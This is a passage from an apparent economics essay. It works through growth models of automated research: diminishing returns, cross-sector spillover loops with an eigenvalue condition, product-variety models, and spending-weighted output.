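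The first row shows that in an economy with a single sector and no diminishing returns to research, any automation of research is enough for explosive growth if θ is at least one.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose β is zero and machines do 5 percent of research. If technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, the singularity is at least 600 years away, and growth would look almost constant for several generations. In the other rows, the delay can be even longer near the threshold.

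The first row is hard to reconcile with past growth. Researchers have long used machines, from laboratory instruments to computers. If machines had done a fifth of research over the last 150 years, with β at zero and θ at one, growth in technology should have at least tripled, but it stayed fairly steady. Either β is well above zero for the economy as a whole, as the growth of the research workforce already suggested, or machines replace researchers less easily than the formula assumes. A single field could still have a β of zero, but the rest of the economy would then need its own equation.

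### Depreciation and falling saving

Machines wear out, and a larger stock needs more replacements. In Solow's growth model, this depreciation stops growth when technology is constant, because each extra machine adds less output than the last but needs just as much replacement. In the loop, technology keeps rising, so there is no fixed size of the machine stock at which replacement uses up all investment.

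The proof from ChatGPT includes a remark on depreciation, which subtracts an amount proportional to k in the equation for k. The opposing term, a^n, eventually becomes much larger, because the growth rate of a rises as a does. The machines cannot all wear out before then, because ideas do not wear out and existing technology always supports some investment. That investment provides some machines, and therefore some research, so A continues to rise.

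Depreciation can delay the singularity by decades, though. In the earlier economy with a β of zero, where machines do all the research and people make the goods, the singularity comes after 79 years if machines never wear out. If 5 percent of them wear out each year and saving does not change, the stock of machines shrinks at first. Technology growth falls from 2 percent to about 1.3 percent over the first three decades, then recovers, and the singularity comes after about 148 years.

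A lower saving rate works in much the same way. It changes the constant in the equation for machines but none of the exponents that determine whether growth explodes. If people in the economy with everlasting machines saved half as much, the singularity would come after 100 years instead of 79. If they saved a tenth as much, it would come after about 161 years.

Saving that keeps falling as people get richer is a more serious objection, because it could in principle cancel the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek answer it for an economy in which machines make all the goods and technology improves at a constant rate. The interest rate there equals what a machine earns, so it rises along with technology. Investors who can earn more by waiting plan for faster growth in their own consumption:

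growth rate of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) ÷ η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how strongly they prefer even consumption over time. With an impatience of 2 percent and η = 2, consumption grows at 4 percent a year when the interest rate is 10 percent, and at 24 percent when it is 50 percent. Consumption cannot outgrow output forever, so output must accelerate too. The argument fails only if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. People would have to become almost indifferent to further gains as the returns to saving became enormous.

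This reply assumes that the owners of capital behave like far-sighted investors, but Trammell and Korinek mention models in which retirees, who have reason to spend soon, hold most of the wealth. It also doesn't establish that savings will go into research. A firm that pays for an invention usually profits from it only until somebody else invents something better, which in an explosion would happen almost immediately. Aghion and colleagues have a model in which each innovation requires a step done by machines and then a step done by people. As the machine step gets faster, inventions become obsolete sooner, so firms pay for less human research and growth can even slow down. This objection is stronger than the ones about depreciation and thrift, but it concerns private profit, so it would be weaker if a government paid for the research, or if one firm owned a whole series of inventions and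 was willing to replace its own products.

### The cases when β is zero

The table shows the type of growth when β is zero, λ is positive, θ is one and the number of people is constant.

| Who does the research | People still needed to make goods | Machines make all goods |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Exponential | Accelerating (Type I) |
| Machines, wholly or in part | Explosive (Type II) | Explosive (Type II) |

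Automating goods production but not research still raises growth in the top left cell, though only to a higher constant rate. With technology growing at 2 percent a year, output grows at 2 percent divided by u. That is 3.3 percent a year when u is 0.6, and 6.7 percent when machines have taken over half of people's tasks and u is 0.3.

Trammell and Korinek show that growth in the bottom right cell is explosive whatever the value of β, even if research gets harder very quickly. When u is zero, machines can multiply exponentially without any improvement in technology. The research workforce then grows exponentially too, and any improvement in technology makes the machines multiply faster.

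Natural resources weaken the results in the right-hand column somewhat, since even fully automated factories need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of output below 5 percent. If that share stays at 5 percent, u cannot fall below 0.05. With human researchers and fully automated goods production, growth is then exponential rather than explosive, at a constant 40 percent a year. With machine researchers and a β of 3.1, growth is still explosive if machines do at least 16 percent of the research.

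## Several sectors whose discoveries speed one another's research

A sector with a fixed research team and a β of zero grows exponentially on its own, but few sectors develop in isolation. Faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better design software helps engineers lay out the next chip. When one sector's technology affects the speed of research in another, economists call the effect a spillover. Davidson and colleagues derive the exact condition under which growth explodes in a network of sectors joined by spillovers.

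Take just two technologies, software (S) and chips (H, for hardware), each with a fixed number of researchers:

growth rate of S = constant × H^σ_S ÷ S^β_S

growth rate of H = constant × S^σ_H ÷ H^β_H

The exponent σ_S is the percentage by which software research speeds up when chips get 1 percent better. The exponent σ_H is the same thing in the other direction. If software improves by 1 percent, chip research speeds up by σ_H percent, which in the long run supports chips that are σ_H/β_H percent better. Those chips speed up software research by σ_S × σ_H/β_H percent. Dividing by β_S gives the further improvement in software that this supports. It is larger than the original 1 percent, and growth explodes, if

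σ_S × σ_H > β_S × β_H

If β_S is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and any positive spillovers in both directions satisfy the condition.

For example, suppose software has a β of 0 and chips a β of 1, with both spillover exponents at 0.5. Software initially grows at 10 percent a year and chips at 3.3 percent. At this three-to-one ratio, both growth rates rise by the same percentage each year, so the ratio stays constant. Every 1 percent improvement in software comes with a third of a percent improvement in chips, which raises software's growth rate by a sixth of a percent. The power p from the formula for explosive growth is therefore one sixth, and the singularity comes after 1/(1/6 × 0.10) = 60 years.

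The table compares this economy with two others in which one of the spillovers is missing. Each cell gives the growth rate of software, then that of chips.

| Year | Spillovers both ways | Only from software to chips | Only from chips to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 3.3% | 10%, 3.3% | 10%, 3.3% |
| 15 | 13%, 4.4% | 10%, 4.0% | 12%, 2.2% |
| 30 | 20%, 6.7% | 10%, 4.5% | 14%, 1.7% |
| 45 | 40%, 13% | 10%, 4.7% | 16%, 1.3% |
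| 54 | 100%, 33% | 10%, 4.8% | 17%, 1.2% |

Without the spillover from chips to software, software keeps growing at 10 percent forever. Chip growth approaches 5 percent, the rate at which better software exactly offsets the growing difficulty of chip research. Both technologies end up growing exponentially, even though software has no diminishing returns and speeds up chip research.

Without the spillover from software to chips, the chip designers are a fixed team with a β of 1, so the growth rate of chips falls over time. Chips never stop improving, though, so software's growth rate keeps rising. It reaches 20 percent in year 90 and has no upper limit, but the growth is accelerating (Type I) rather than explosive.

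A sector without diminishing returns therefore makes growth explode only if its progress speeds up research in other sectors and their discoveries in turn speed up its own research. A long chain of industries that all depend on software would not be enough if none of their discoveries made software research faster.

### The condition for a whole network

With more than two sectors there may be many loops, and some sectors belong to several at once. One can collect all the links in a table called the feedback matrix. For the example, it looks like this:

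| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to software | +1% | +0.5% |
| Yearly addition to chip performance | +0.5% | 0% |

The entries on the diagonal are 1 − β for each sector, and the others are the spillover exponents. Growth speeds up if some mix of improvements raises every sector's yearly addition by a larger percentage than it raises the technology itself. Here, a mix of 1 percent better software and 0.41 percent better chips raises the two yearly additions by 1.21 and 0.5 percent. Both figures are about 1.21 times the improvement in the same sector. Mathematicians call a factor that is the same in every row an eigenvalue of the matrix, and 1.21 is the largest one here. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* restates the general result, with M for the feedback matrix and ρ(M) for its largest eigenvalue, progress accelerates by itself if

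ρ(M) > 1

"Largest" must mean the highest number, not the one furthest from zero. For example, a single sector with a β of 3 has an entry of −2, and its growth fades even though −2 is further from zero than 1.

For sectors arranged in one simple ring, the test again compares the product of all the spillover exponents with the product of all the β's. Longer rings tend to be weaker. If better software speeds up chip design, better chips speed up materials science, and better materials speed up software research, three spillover exponents of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, compared with 0.25 for a ring of two sectors. If software's β is zero and the other two are 1, growth still explodes, but when software starts out growing at 10 percent a year, the singularity now comes after 140 years.

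Several loops can pass the test together even if none would pass alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same mathematics to AI laboratories that use their own models for research and learn from one another. He measures how much further improvement a small improvement at each laboratory produces, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. For example, a 1 percent improvement in AI at either of two laboratories might lead to another 0.7 percent at the same laboratory and 0.4 percent at the other. Studying either laboratory separately would suggest that its gains die out, since 0.7 is less than one. But the two together gain 1.1 percent for every 1 percent, so improvements build on each other.

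Even below the threshold, spillovers magnify growth. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) describes how faster growth of research effort in one technology spreads to technologies that draw on it, and may return to the first and start the process again. Suppose software and chips both have a β of 1, the spillovers are still 0.5, and λ is 1. If the number of software researchers grows by 4 percent a year and the number of chip designers is constant, software grows at 5.3 percent instead of the 4 percent it would reach without spillovers, and chips grow at 2.7 percent instead of slowing towards zero. Stronger spillovers raise both rates, which increase without limit as the product of the spillovers approaches the product of the β's. Beyond that point, no steady path exists.

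All of this assumes that a discovery in one sector helps the others immediately, but a new chip has to be designed, produced and installed before anyone can use it. Burtsev includes a delay between an improvement and its return. He finds that more research effort cannot make small gains multiply faster than the natural logarithm of the loop's strength, divided by the delay. For the two laboratories, with a strength of 1.1 and a delay of one year, the limit is about 9.5 percent a year.

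A fixed delay also rules out a singularity in the strict sense, where output becomes infinite in a finite time. If software research this year can use only last year's chips, its speed this year is finite, and so is the speed of everything that depends on it. The same holds in every later year. Growth can still accelerate and become extremely fast, but a singularity would be possible only if the delays kept shrinking towards zero.

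### A β of zero in one sector of a network

Davidson and colleagues remark that a β of zero in any one sector of a network is enough for explosive growth, though it is not enough when there is only one technology. The feedback matrix confirms this for a network in which every sector can eventually affect every other. A lone sector with a β of zero has a matrix with a single entry, 1. In a loop, the sector's progress also speeds up research in other sectors, which in turn speeds up its own, so the largest eigenvalue must be above 1. For example, software with a β of zero could grow at a steady rate only if chips stopped improving, which cannot happen while better software keeps speeding up chip research.

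The remark also weakens the knife-edge objection, because β no longer has to be exactly zero. In the two-sector example, the product of the spillovers is 0.25 and the β of chips is 1, so growth explodes at any software β below 0.25. If software again starts at 10 percent a year, and chips start at the rate that keeps the ratio between the two growth rates constant, the singularity comes after 60 years when software's β is 0, after 100 years when it is 0.1 and after 300 years when it is 0.2. Steady exponential growth is now the knife-edge case, because it requires the product of the βs to equal the product of the spillovers exactly.

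How much this helps depends on the strength of the spillovers. If both spillover exponents were 0.1 instead of 0.5, software's β would have to be below 0.01 for a singularity to occur. Even if β were zero, the singularity would be 1,100 years away. The claim that any one sector is enough is therefore mathematically correct, but a sector with weak links to the rest of the network would be little evidence of explosive growth in the next century.

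The result also relies on spillovers being multiplicative. In the equations above, a better chip makes every software researcher more productive, so chips contribute more in absolute terms as software advances. If better chips instead added a separate amount to each year's software progress, the network would grow only exponentially, however strong its links were. Huang and Zenou (2020) model a similar outcome, in which the growth rate of knowledge equals the largest eigenvalue of the innovation network, so a stronger link raises the growth rate but doesn't make it increase over time. Multiplication seems to describe chips and software better, because a faster chip shortens every experiment a researcher runs on it. Addition may be more accurate for fields that only occasionally use a finished result from elsewhere.

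### How automation closes the loop

Growth in rich economies has been steady even though industries have always learned from one another. If a sector with a β of zero had been part of a strong loop all that time, growth should have sped up, so either there was no such sector or its loop was weak. Automating research with AI strengthens these loops, so steady growth in the past is a poor guide to growth after automation.

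The amount of work that AI can do depends on three things multiplied together: how efficient the software is, how fast each chip is, and how many chips there are. Call the product the AI workforce:

AI workforce = S × H × K

K is the stock of capital, and the number of chips rises in proportion to it. Let AI do a share f_S of the tasks in software research, while a fixed number of people do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of one between them, the growth rate of software is

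growth rate of S = constant × (S × H × K)^(λ_S × f_S) ÷ S^β_S

Automating software research makes software an input to its own research, which lowers its degree of diminishing returns from β_S to β_S − λ_S × f_S. It also makes chips an input, which creates a spillover from chips to software with an exponent of λ_S × f_S, even if chips had no effect on software research before. Automating chip research creates a spillover from software to chips in the same way, and the two spillovers form a closed loop.

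If the number of chips is fixed, the two-sector condition becomes

(λ_S × f_S) × (λ_H × f_H) > (β_S − λ_S × f_S) × (β_H − λ_H × f_H)

Multiplying out the right-hand side produces the same product that stands on the left, so it cancels. Dividing what remains by β_S × β_H leaves f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H > 1, where r is λ/β for each sector. (If automation pushes either bracket on the right down to zero or below, growth explodes anyway.)

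The number of chips grows too, because a richer economy can buy more of them. To include this, raise the AI workforce by 1 percent and trace what comes back. Software improves by f_S × r_S percent in the long run, and chips by f_H × r_H percent. In the production of goods, AI does a share f_Y of the tasks that people do now, so output rises by f_Y percent once the capital stock has caught up. Finally, the AI workforce speeds up research on the general technology A that raises output everywhere. A improves by f_A × r_A percent, and capital accumulation amplifies the effect on output to f_A × r_A/(1−α) percent. The last two effects pay for more chips. Growth explodes if the four together give back more than the original 1 percent:

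f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A/(1−α) > 1

The first and last terms alone give the single-sector condition that Aghion and colleagues studied. The terms add together because every loop runs through the AI workforce. For example, contributions of 0.5 from software, 0.4 from chips and 0.15 from goods sum to 1.05, which is enough, though each alone falls well short.

A sector with a β near zero can supply almost the whole sum. If software's β is 0.05 and λ is 1, r_S is 20, and automating 5 percent of software research reaches the threshold without the other terms. At a β of 0.01, automating 1 percent would be enough. As in the single-sector case, though, growth accelerates slowly when the automated share is this small. If software's β is zero, 5 percent of its research is automated, and the stock of chips is fixed in number and quality, software that initially improves at 40 percent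 a year would take 50 years to reach the singularity.

Fully automated software research gives the same result even with ordinary diminishing returns. If r_S and f_S are both 1, then λ_S equals β_S, and the effective degree of diminishing returns, β_S − λ_S × f_S, is zero. Software then grows exponentially on its own, and any other positive term in the sum makes its growth explosive. Suppose software initially grows at 40 percent a year, λ is 1, and AI does 10 percent of the research on chips, whose β is 0.25. Chips improving at 3.5 percent a year are enough to bring the singularity after about 29 years, even if the number of chips never increases.

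*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the loop through output can run through the revenue of a single AI firm, so the whole economy doesn't need to grow faster. Better models bring in more money, which buys more computing, which trains better models. If models that are 1 percent more capable raised revenue by 2 percent, and 1 percent more training computing made models 0.6 percent more capable, this loop would have a strength of 1.2, and progress would accelerate even without better algorithms. However, one firm can expand this way only while its orders are too small to push up the price of chips. If all AI firms tried it at once, chip production would have to grow as fast as their spending.

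### Network models that leave explosion out

Economists studied innovation networks before they became interested in automated research, mostly to learn where research money does the most good. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, build such a network from over 36 million patents granted or filed around the world between 1976 and 2020, linking technologies by the share of one's patent citations that go to another. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central of the 131 technology classes. According to their model, moving American researchers to where they contribute most would be worth as much as 8 percent more consumption in every year.

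In Liu and Ma's baseline model, the exponents of all the technologies that feed into a sector's research, including its own, add up to exactly one. They state that this implies "sustained and nonexplosive growth". In the notation used here, each sector's β equals the sum of the spillovers it receives, so its diminishing returns exactly cancel the spillovers from other sectors. A sector without diminishing returns, whose β is zero, could then receive no spillovers, so it could not belong to a loop with any other sector. The assumption therefore excludes the case in which one such sector makes growth explode.

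Even if the exponents added up to more than one, growth in Liu and Ma's model would accelerate without exploding. Each doubling of a sector's yearly innovations relative to its existing knowledge adds the same number of percentage points to its growth rate, whereas in the ideas production function, doubling yearly discoveries doubles the growth rate. Liu and Ma chose their form so that they could solve exactly for the best allocation of researchers. The choice does little harm for that purpose, but it means their model is not evidence against an explosion.

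Their patent data also cannot show how strong the loops are, because citation shares add up to one by construction, whether the cited discoveries doubled the speed of research or barely affected it. The data do support the claim that the links exist and have a direction. Liu and Ma use changes in the tax treatment of research to separate cause from coincidence, and find that a sector's innovation responds to earlier discoveries in the sectors it cites, but not to those in sectors that cite it. A closed loop therefore needs a separate link in each direction, and evidence of one does not establish the other. Loops may also cross borders. In American patents, 70 percent of citations are to other American patents, but in China, South Korea and Germany the domestic share is well below half. A country could have a sector with a β of zero while the other half of its loop was abroad.

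Ngai and Samaniego (2011), in *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries*, ask why some industries improve so much faster than others. They allow the ideas production function to differ between industries, but study the economy on a balanced growth path, which again rules out explosive growth by assumption. This is reasonable for explaining past growth in American industries, which was not explosive, but it cannot show what would happen if machines took over the research.

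Their results still bear on whether some industries progress quickly because their β is low. Ngai and Samaniego (2009) concludes that industries differ mainly in how quickly returns fall as an industry does more research, which corresponds to λ. Differences in how far new knowledge builds on old, which correspond to β, would imply patterns of research spending that do not match the data. An early draft, *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2008), had concluded that how far new knowledge builds on old was the primary factor. The same two economists reached these different answers a year apart, which suggests that λ and β are hard to separate using industry data. If the later answer is right, rapid progress in an industry is weak evidence that its β is near zero.

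### How an economy-wide β hides the sector that matters

Estimates of β for the whole economy average over sectors, usually weighting each by how much people spend on it, which has little to do with how much the sector contributes to a feedback loop.

Suppose research effort grows by 4 percent a year in every sector and λ is 1. Software makes up 2 percent of the economy and has a β of 0.2, so it grows at 20 percent a year. Everything else has a β of 3 and grows at 1.3 percent. Technology then grows at about 1.7 percent on average, from which an economist would infer an r of 0.43 and a β of 2.3. With labour's exponent at 0.6, the single-sector formula gives 0.43/0.6, or about 0.7. The economist would conclude that growth could not explode even if machines did all the research, as long as people still made the goods. But software's r is 5, so automating a little over 20 percent of software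 research would be enough for explosive growth.

The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the fast 2 percent of the economy made visual effects for films, it would raise average growth by exactly as much, but automating its research would not enlarge the AI workforce, and better effects would not help anybody do research. The measured r would therefore overstate what automation could achieve.

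Measuring each sector separately avoids the averaging but creates another problem, because part of a sector's progress comes from discoveries in other sectors. In the example where software speeds up chip research but not the reverse, a constant number of chip designers eventually produces steady growth of 5 percent a year. The true β of chips is 1, and all of this steady growth comes from software, but data on chips alone would suggest a β of zero, for which any amount of automation would be enough for explosive growth. If people still did all the software research, then with λ at 1 and a fixed stock of chips, automating even 90 percent of chip research would only raise chip growth to a higher constant rate.

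## Many product lines that divide the researchers among them

A sector is a collection of products, and its speed of progress depends on how many researchers work on each one. Some growth models use this to answer Jones's objection, by letting the number of products rise with the population. Economists call them second-generation models, or Schumpeterian models after Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products and firms displace old ones. If these models are right, a sector where research never gets harder could gain many more researchers without speeding up, because they would be spread over more products.

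Suppose R researchers divide themselves evenly among N products, and β is zero within each product:

growth rate of each product's technology = constant × (R ÷ N)^λ

If firms offer one product for every ten researchers, then N = R ÷ 10, and the size of the workforce drops out:

growth rate of each product's technology = constant × 10^λ

Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers spread evenly across 100 products, and each product improves by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. If the number of products stayed at 100, growth would double to 4 percent (with λ = 1).

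The number of products rises with the population because firms keep launching products until another one would only cover its costs. Twice as many customers can support twice as many products. *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* (Howitt, 1999) describes this as a fragmentation of demand, which stops the reward for any one innovation from rising with population.

The extra products still raise output per person. In these models, it is proportional to A × N^(1/(θ−1)), where N is the number of products and θ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. If θ is 4, doubling the number of products raises output per person by 26 percent. That is a one-time gain, whereas doubling the growth rate would bring larger gains every year.

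### Better versions and new products

*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) introduced the first model of this kind. Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who observed in 1935 that inventors often meet the same need in many different ways. Gilfillan found 20 devices that could replace the linkage James Watt designed to guide a piston rod, and a book that listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young argued that a larger market may pay for more solutions to a problem instead of faster improvement of each one. If every solution needs its own researchers to keep improving, research effort can rise without raising growth.

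In Young's model, a firm chooses how much better to make the next generation of its product. The cost rises steeply with the size of the improvement:

cost of a product = constant × e^(μ × new quality ÷ old quality)

The firm stops where making the product 1 percent better would raise its cost by the same percentage as its sales. This gives

μ × new quality ÷ old quality = θ − 1

If θ is 4 and μ is 2.5, each generation is 1.2 times as good as the last. The number of customers doesn't appear in the equation, so a larger market raises the number of products in proportion but doesn't change the rate of improvement.

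Young notes that Peretto, and Smulders and van de Klundert, independently found that new products could cancel the effect of a larger economy on growth. The result depends on a difference between improving products and creating new ones. Better versions build on earlier versions, so a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement, but new products do not make the next one easier to launch. Young shows that if they did, as in Romer's model, the range of products would grow faster in a larger economy and the scale effect would return. The scale effect can also be negative, because firms in a larger economy improve each product more slowly if a wider choice of products makes customers less responsive to quality.

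This case also depends on a knife-edge condition, because N has to rise in exact proportion to R. If N rises with R^0.9 instead, and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, research per product grows by 0.4 percent a year, and at λ = 1 the growth rate doubles every 173 years. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, cite evidence from Laincz and Peretto that the number of American firms has risen with population, while the number of research workers per firm has been roughly stable. That supports the general pattern, but "roughly stable" could easily include a drift of 0.4 percent a year.

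### Why not have fewer products?

Trammell raises a different objection in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. He argues that almost all of these models imply an absurdly large gain from narrowing the range of products. If ten researchers per product sustain steady growth, and the economy drops half its products and moves their researchers to the rest, each remaining product has twenty researchers and improves twice as fast. The models also assume that people can make up for lost variety with enough of the remaining products, so faster growth eventually compensates them for the narrower choice.

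With θ at 4, λ at 1 and initial growth of 2 percent, halving the range of products immediately lowers output per person by 21 percent. But growth rises to 4 percent, which makes up the loss in less than twelve years. After a century, output per person is almost six times what it would have been with the full range.

The economy could then halve the range again after ten years, after another five, after another two and a half, and so on. Each interval is half as long as the one before, but products improve twice as fast, so they get 49 percent better in every interval. Even with the 21 percent loss from each cut, output rises by 18 percent per interval. Infinitely many intervals fit into 20 years, so output becomes infinite by year 20 with a fixed number of human researchers. A deeper first cut would make this happen arbitrarily soon.

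Trammell grants that this takes the models too literally. A real economy cannot have half a product, and a researcher cannot switch from shoes to semiconductors overnight. But the gain is still very large without the infinite sequence. Reducing the range of products to a hundredth of its size would lower output by 78 percent at first, and growth of 200 percent a year would make up the loss in about nine months. If λ were one half, making up the loss would take about eight and a half years.

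His February 2026 paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a one-time, roughly hundredfold rise in output. Private firms might miss this opportunity because inventors need a monopoly to recover their costs, and it is easier to get one by launching something new. But a government could have paid for research on existing products instead, and it is hard to believe that every country overlooked a gain of that size.

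One response is to deny that quantity can replace variety. Candles are a poor substitute for a telephone, however many a household owns. Trammell accepts that unusual preferences could produce steady growth, but he thinks the model would need careful tuning. As people tire of existing products, they value each proportional increase in variety more, so new products contribute more and more to growth. To hold growth steady, firms would have to be ever less productive at making the newest products, or the range of products would have to grow more slowly by just the right amount. Trammell adds that two models by Peretto and a co-author avoid the usual knife-edge condition but make the excess of variety even worse.

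### Severe limits on research per product

The other assumption that would stop a narrower product range from producing infinite output in a short time is that adding researchers to a product achieves very little. Trammell finds this in only one of the models, Young's, where the cost of an improvement rises exponentially with its size, so progress depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of research effort. In the example with a μ of 2.5, each generation is 1.2 times as good as the last. Spending a thousand times as much on each product would make each generation 4 times as good as the last, and spending a million times as much would make it only 6.7 times as good.

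The gain can still be large. Young found that the market offers too many products and improves them too slowly, because firms ignore how their improvements help later inventors. If people value consumption one product generation from now two thirds as much as consumption today, his equations imply that each generation should be 3.6 times as good as the last, and that the economy would have about a four-hundredth as many products. Only even more severe limits than those in the example would prevent a result like this.

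In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, Trammell calls the assumption of such severe limits empirically questionable and objects that it almost rules out scale effects from the start. If extra researchers barely speed up work on a product, a growing workforce would not have raised growth much even with a fixed range of products, so the multiplication of products would explain very little. He concludes that this multiplication is not the main reason growth has stayed steady.

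This is a strong objection to the models as a complete explanation, but product variety may still absorb some research effort. A weaker version, in which β is somewhat above zero and new products absorb part of the extra effort, would imply less waste.

### New products that reset the difficulty

Product-level data pose another problem for the older models, because research seems to get harder within individual products too. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues accept this and try to explain steady growth anyway. In their model, existing firms improve their products until they run out of ideas, and new firms introduce products that still have room for improvement. Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into single-lens reflex cameras. When there was little left to improve, digital cameras gave engineers new problems to work on, such as sensors and image processing.

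The calibration uses American business data and treats each workplace as a product. A product can be improved for a little over four years on average. At any time, about 40 percent of products are still improving, by about 4.4 percent a year, which contributes 1.78 percentage points to annual growth in income per person. Growth in the number of products adds 0.33 points. New products start out worse than average, which subtracts 0.11 points and brings the total to 2 percent. If population growth fell from 1 percent a year to zero, income per person would still grow by 1.78 percent a year.

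Research gets harder on every product, yet the economy as a whole behaves as if β were zero. This follows from the assumption that new products always start at 87 percent of the current average quality, however advanced that average is, and always take the same amount of labour to invent. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues acknowledge that if new products started at a fixed quality, improvements would disappear along with the old products and average quality would stop growing. Quality growth would also fade if the starting quality rose even slightly less than in proportion to the average. The exact proportionality that critics of the linear model objected to therefore remains, in the starting quality of new products. Evidence that newer American factories are more productive than earlier ones shows that new firms build on existing technology, but not that they keep up exactly with the average.

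To deal with Trammell's objection, the model also assumes a cap on how fast a product can improve. Below the cap, doubling the number of people who develop a product raises its rate of improvement by 41 percent. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, who credit Trammell and Jones with pointing out the problem, set the cap high enough that it never affects firms in the market, so they cannot estimate it from their data. If it is far above 4.4 percent, an economy with fewer products could still grow much faster. Their policy experiments also suggest that growth is faster when research is concentrated on fewer products. A 10 percent subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while the same subsidy for inventing new products lowers it by 0.43 points.

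### When AI does the research

What automation would do in these models depends on how many AI researchers each product gets, and on how much they can achieve there.

Suppose first that each product's technology can improve by at most 5 percent a year, even when research is automated. If machines also make all the goods, the growth rate of output rises in proportion to the level of technology, as it did with human researchers. If technology improves by 5 percent a year instead of 2, the growth rate of output eventually doubles every 14 years instead of every 35, but there is still no singularity. Young's equation has no strict ceiling, but with a fixed range of products, growth rises too slowly with research effort to produce a singularity.

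The limit might rise, though. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to test some changes before they can plan the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at once. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, but that this could change when AI researchers become abundant. If the 5 percent limit doubled with each doubling of technology and growth always stayed at the limit, the singularity would come after 20 years. If the limit rose by only 7 percent per doubling, the singularity would take about 200 years.

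The second possibility is that there is no severe limit, and that human researchers have been spread over far too many products. AI researchers who concentrated on a few products could then produce explosive growth. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, they would not have to be smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of a few generations ago. Trammell suggests that they might coordinate better, partly because AI models presumably won't leave a company to found a competitor. He considers this possibility much less plausible than the first, since it requires the world to have been extremely inefficient.

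In the third case, the number of products grows as fast as the number of AI researchers. If both grow a thousandfold, each product has as many researchers as before and improves no faster. Trammell and Korinek point out that in many Schumpeterian models, capital is already the only input to research. Growth in these models is still steady because firms do not pay for inventions that would become obsolete too soon.

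Whether the number of products would keep pace with research depends on the cost of launching one. If AI cut that cost as much as it cut the cost of improving a product, firms might well do more of both. If a launch still required human salespeople, regulators and builders, the number of products would lag behind and research per product would rise. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues make the same point about population, warning that growth would speed up if the number of firms did not keep up with it.

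The table compares the three cases, leaving out the direct benefit of variety.

| Assumption about research per product | AI does the research, people make the goods | Machines do both |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit on each product's growth | Exponential, at most at the limit | Accelerating (Type I) |
| No severe limit, and AI concentrates on a few products | Explosive (Type II) | Explosive (Type II) |
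| Products multiply as fast as AI researchers | Exponential, at today's rate | Accelerating (Type I) |

In the third case, the increasing variety of products makes output grow a little faster. If θ is 4 and the number of products rises in proportion to output, 2 percent growth in each product's technology leads to 3 percent growth in output.

The effect is much larger if machines make all the goods and the range of products grows with the number of machines. Doubling both then raises output about 2.5-fold, so the economy can build more than twice as many new machines a year. The two accelerating cases in the table then become explosive, even if no product improves faster than it does today. But this result requires every doubling of the range to make the economy another 26 percent more productive, even when there are already trillions of products.

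## Fast and slow sectors that cannot replace each other in output

Most of the models so far give the whole economy one level of technology, so a discovery raises the output of everything at once. But people buy many different things, and even unlimited software is no substitute for a house or dementia care. If products are poor substitutes for each other, one sector can grow explosively while total output grows only slightly faster than before.

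### Growth rates weighted by spending

Statisticians calculate the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's total output, by weighting each sector's growth rate by its share of spending. With one fast and one slow sector, this gives:

growth rate of output = fast share × fast growth rate + slow share × slow growth rate

In an example from *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026), a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, so 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to the total.

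The shares change as one sector pulls ahead. Let θ now be the elasticity of substitution between the products of the two sectors. At θ = 1, the shares stay constant, so a sector with half of all spending always contributes half of its growth rate. If θ is below one, the price of the fast sector's product falls by more than its quantity rises, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it:

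fast spending ÷ slow spending = constant × (fast quantity ÷ slow quantity)^(−(1−θ)/θ)

At θ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. If the fast sector's output grows tenfold relative to the slow sector's, its relative price falls to a hundredth of its earlier level and relative spending on it falls to a tenth.

Suppose two sectors start equal, with θ at 0.5. One grows by 100 percent a year and the other by 1 percent. The last column shows how much the fast sector would have raised total output if the slow sector had not grown.

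| Fast quantity relative to slow | Fast share of spending | Growth of total output | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.998 |
| Infinite | 0% | 1% | 2 |

Total growth falls from about 50 percent to 2 percent in less than seven years, although the fast sector never slows down. Even an infinite amount of the fast sector's product would only double total output.

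An explosion in the fast sector doesn't raise this ceiling. Suppose one sector follows the explosive path, with output that initially grows at 5 percent a year and becomes infinite in year 20, while an equally large sector doesn't grow at all. Total output initially grows at 2.5 percent a year. Its growth rate rises gradually to 5 percent in year 20, when total output has doubled, and then drops to zero.

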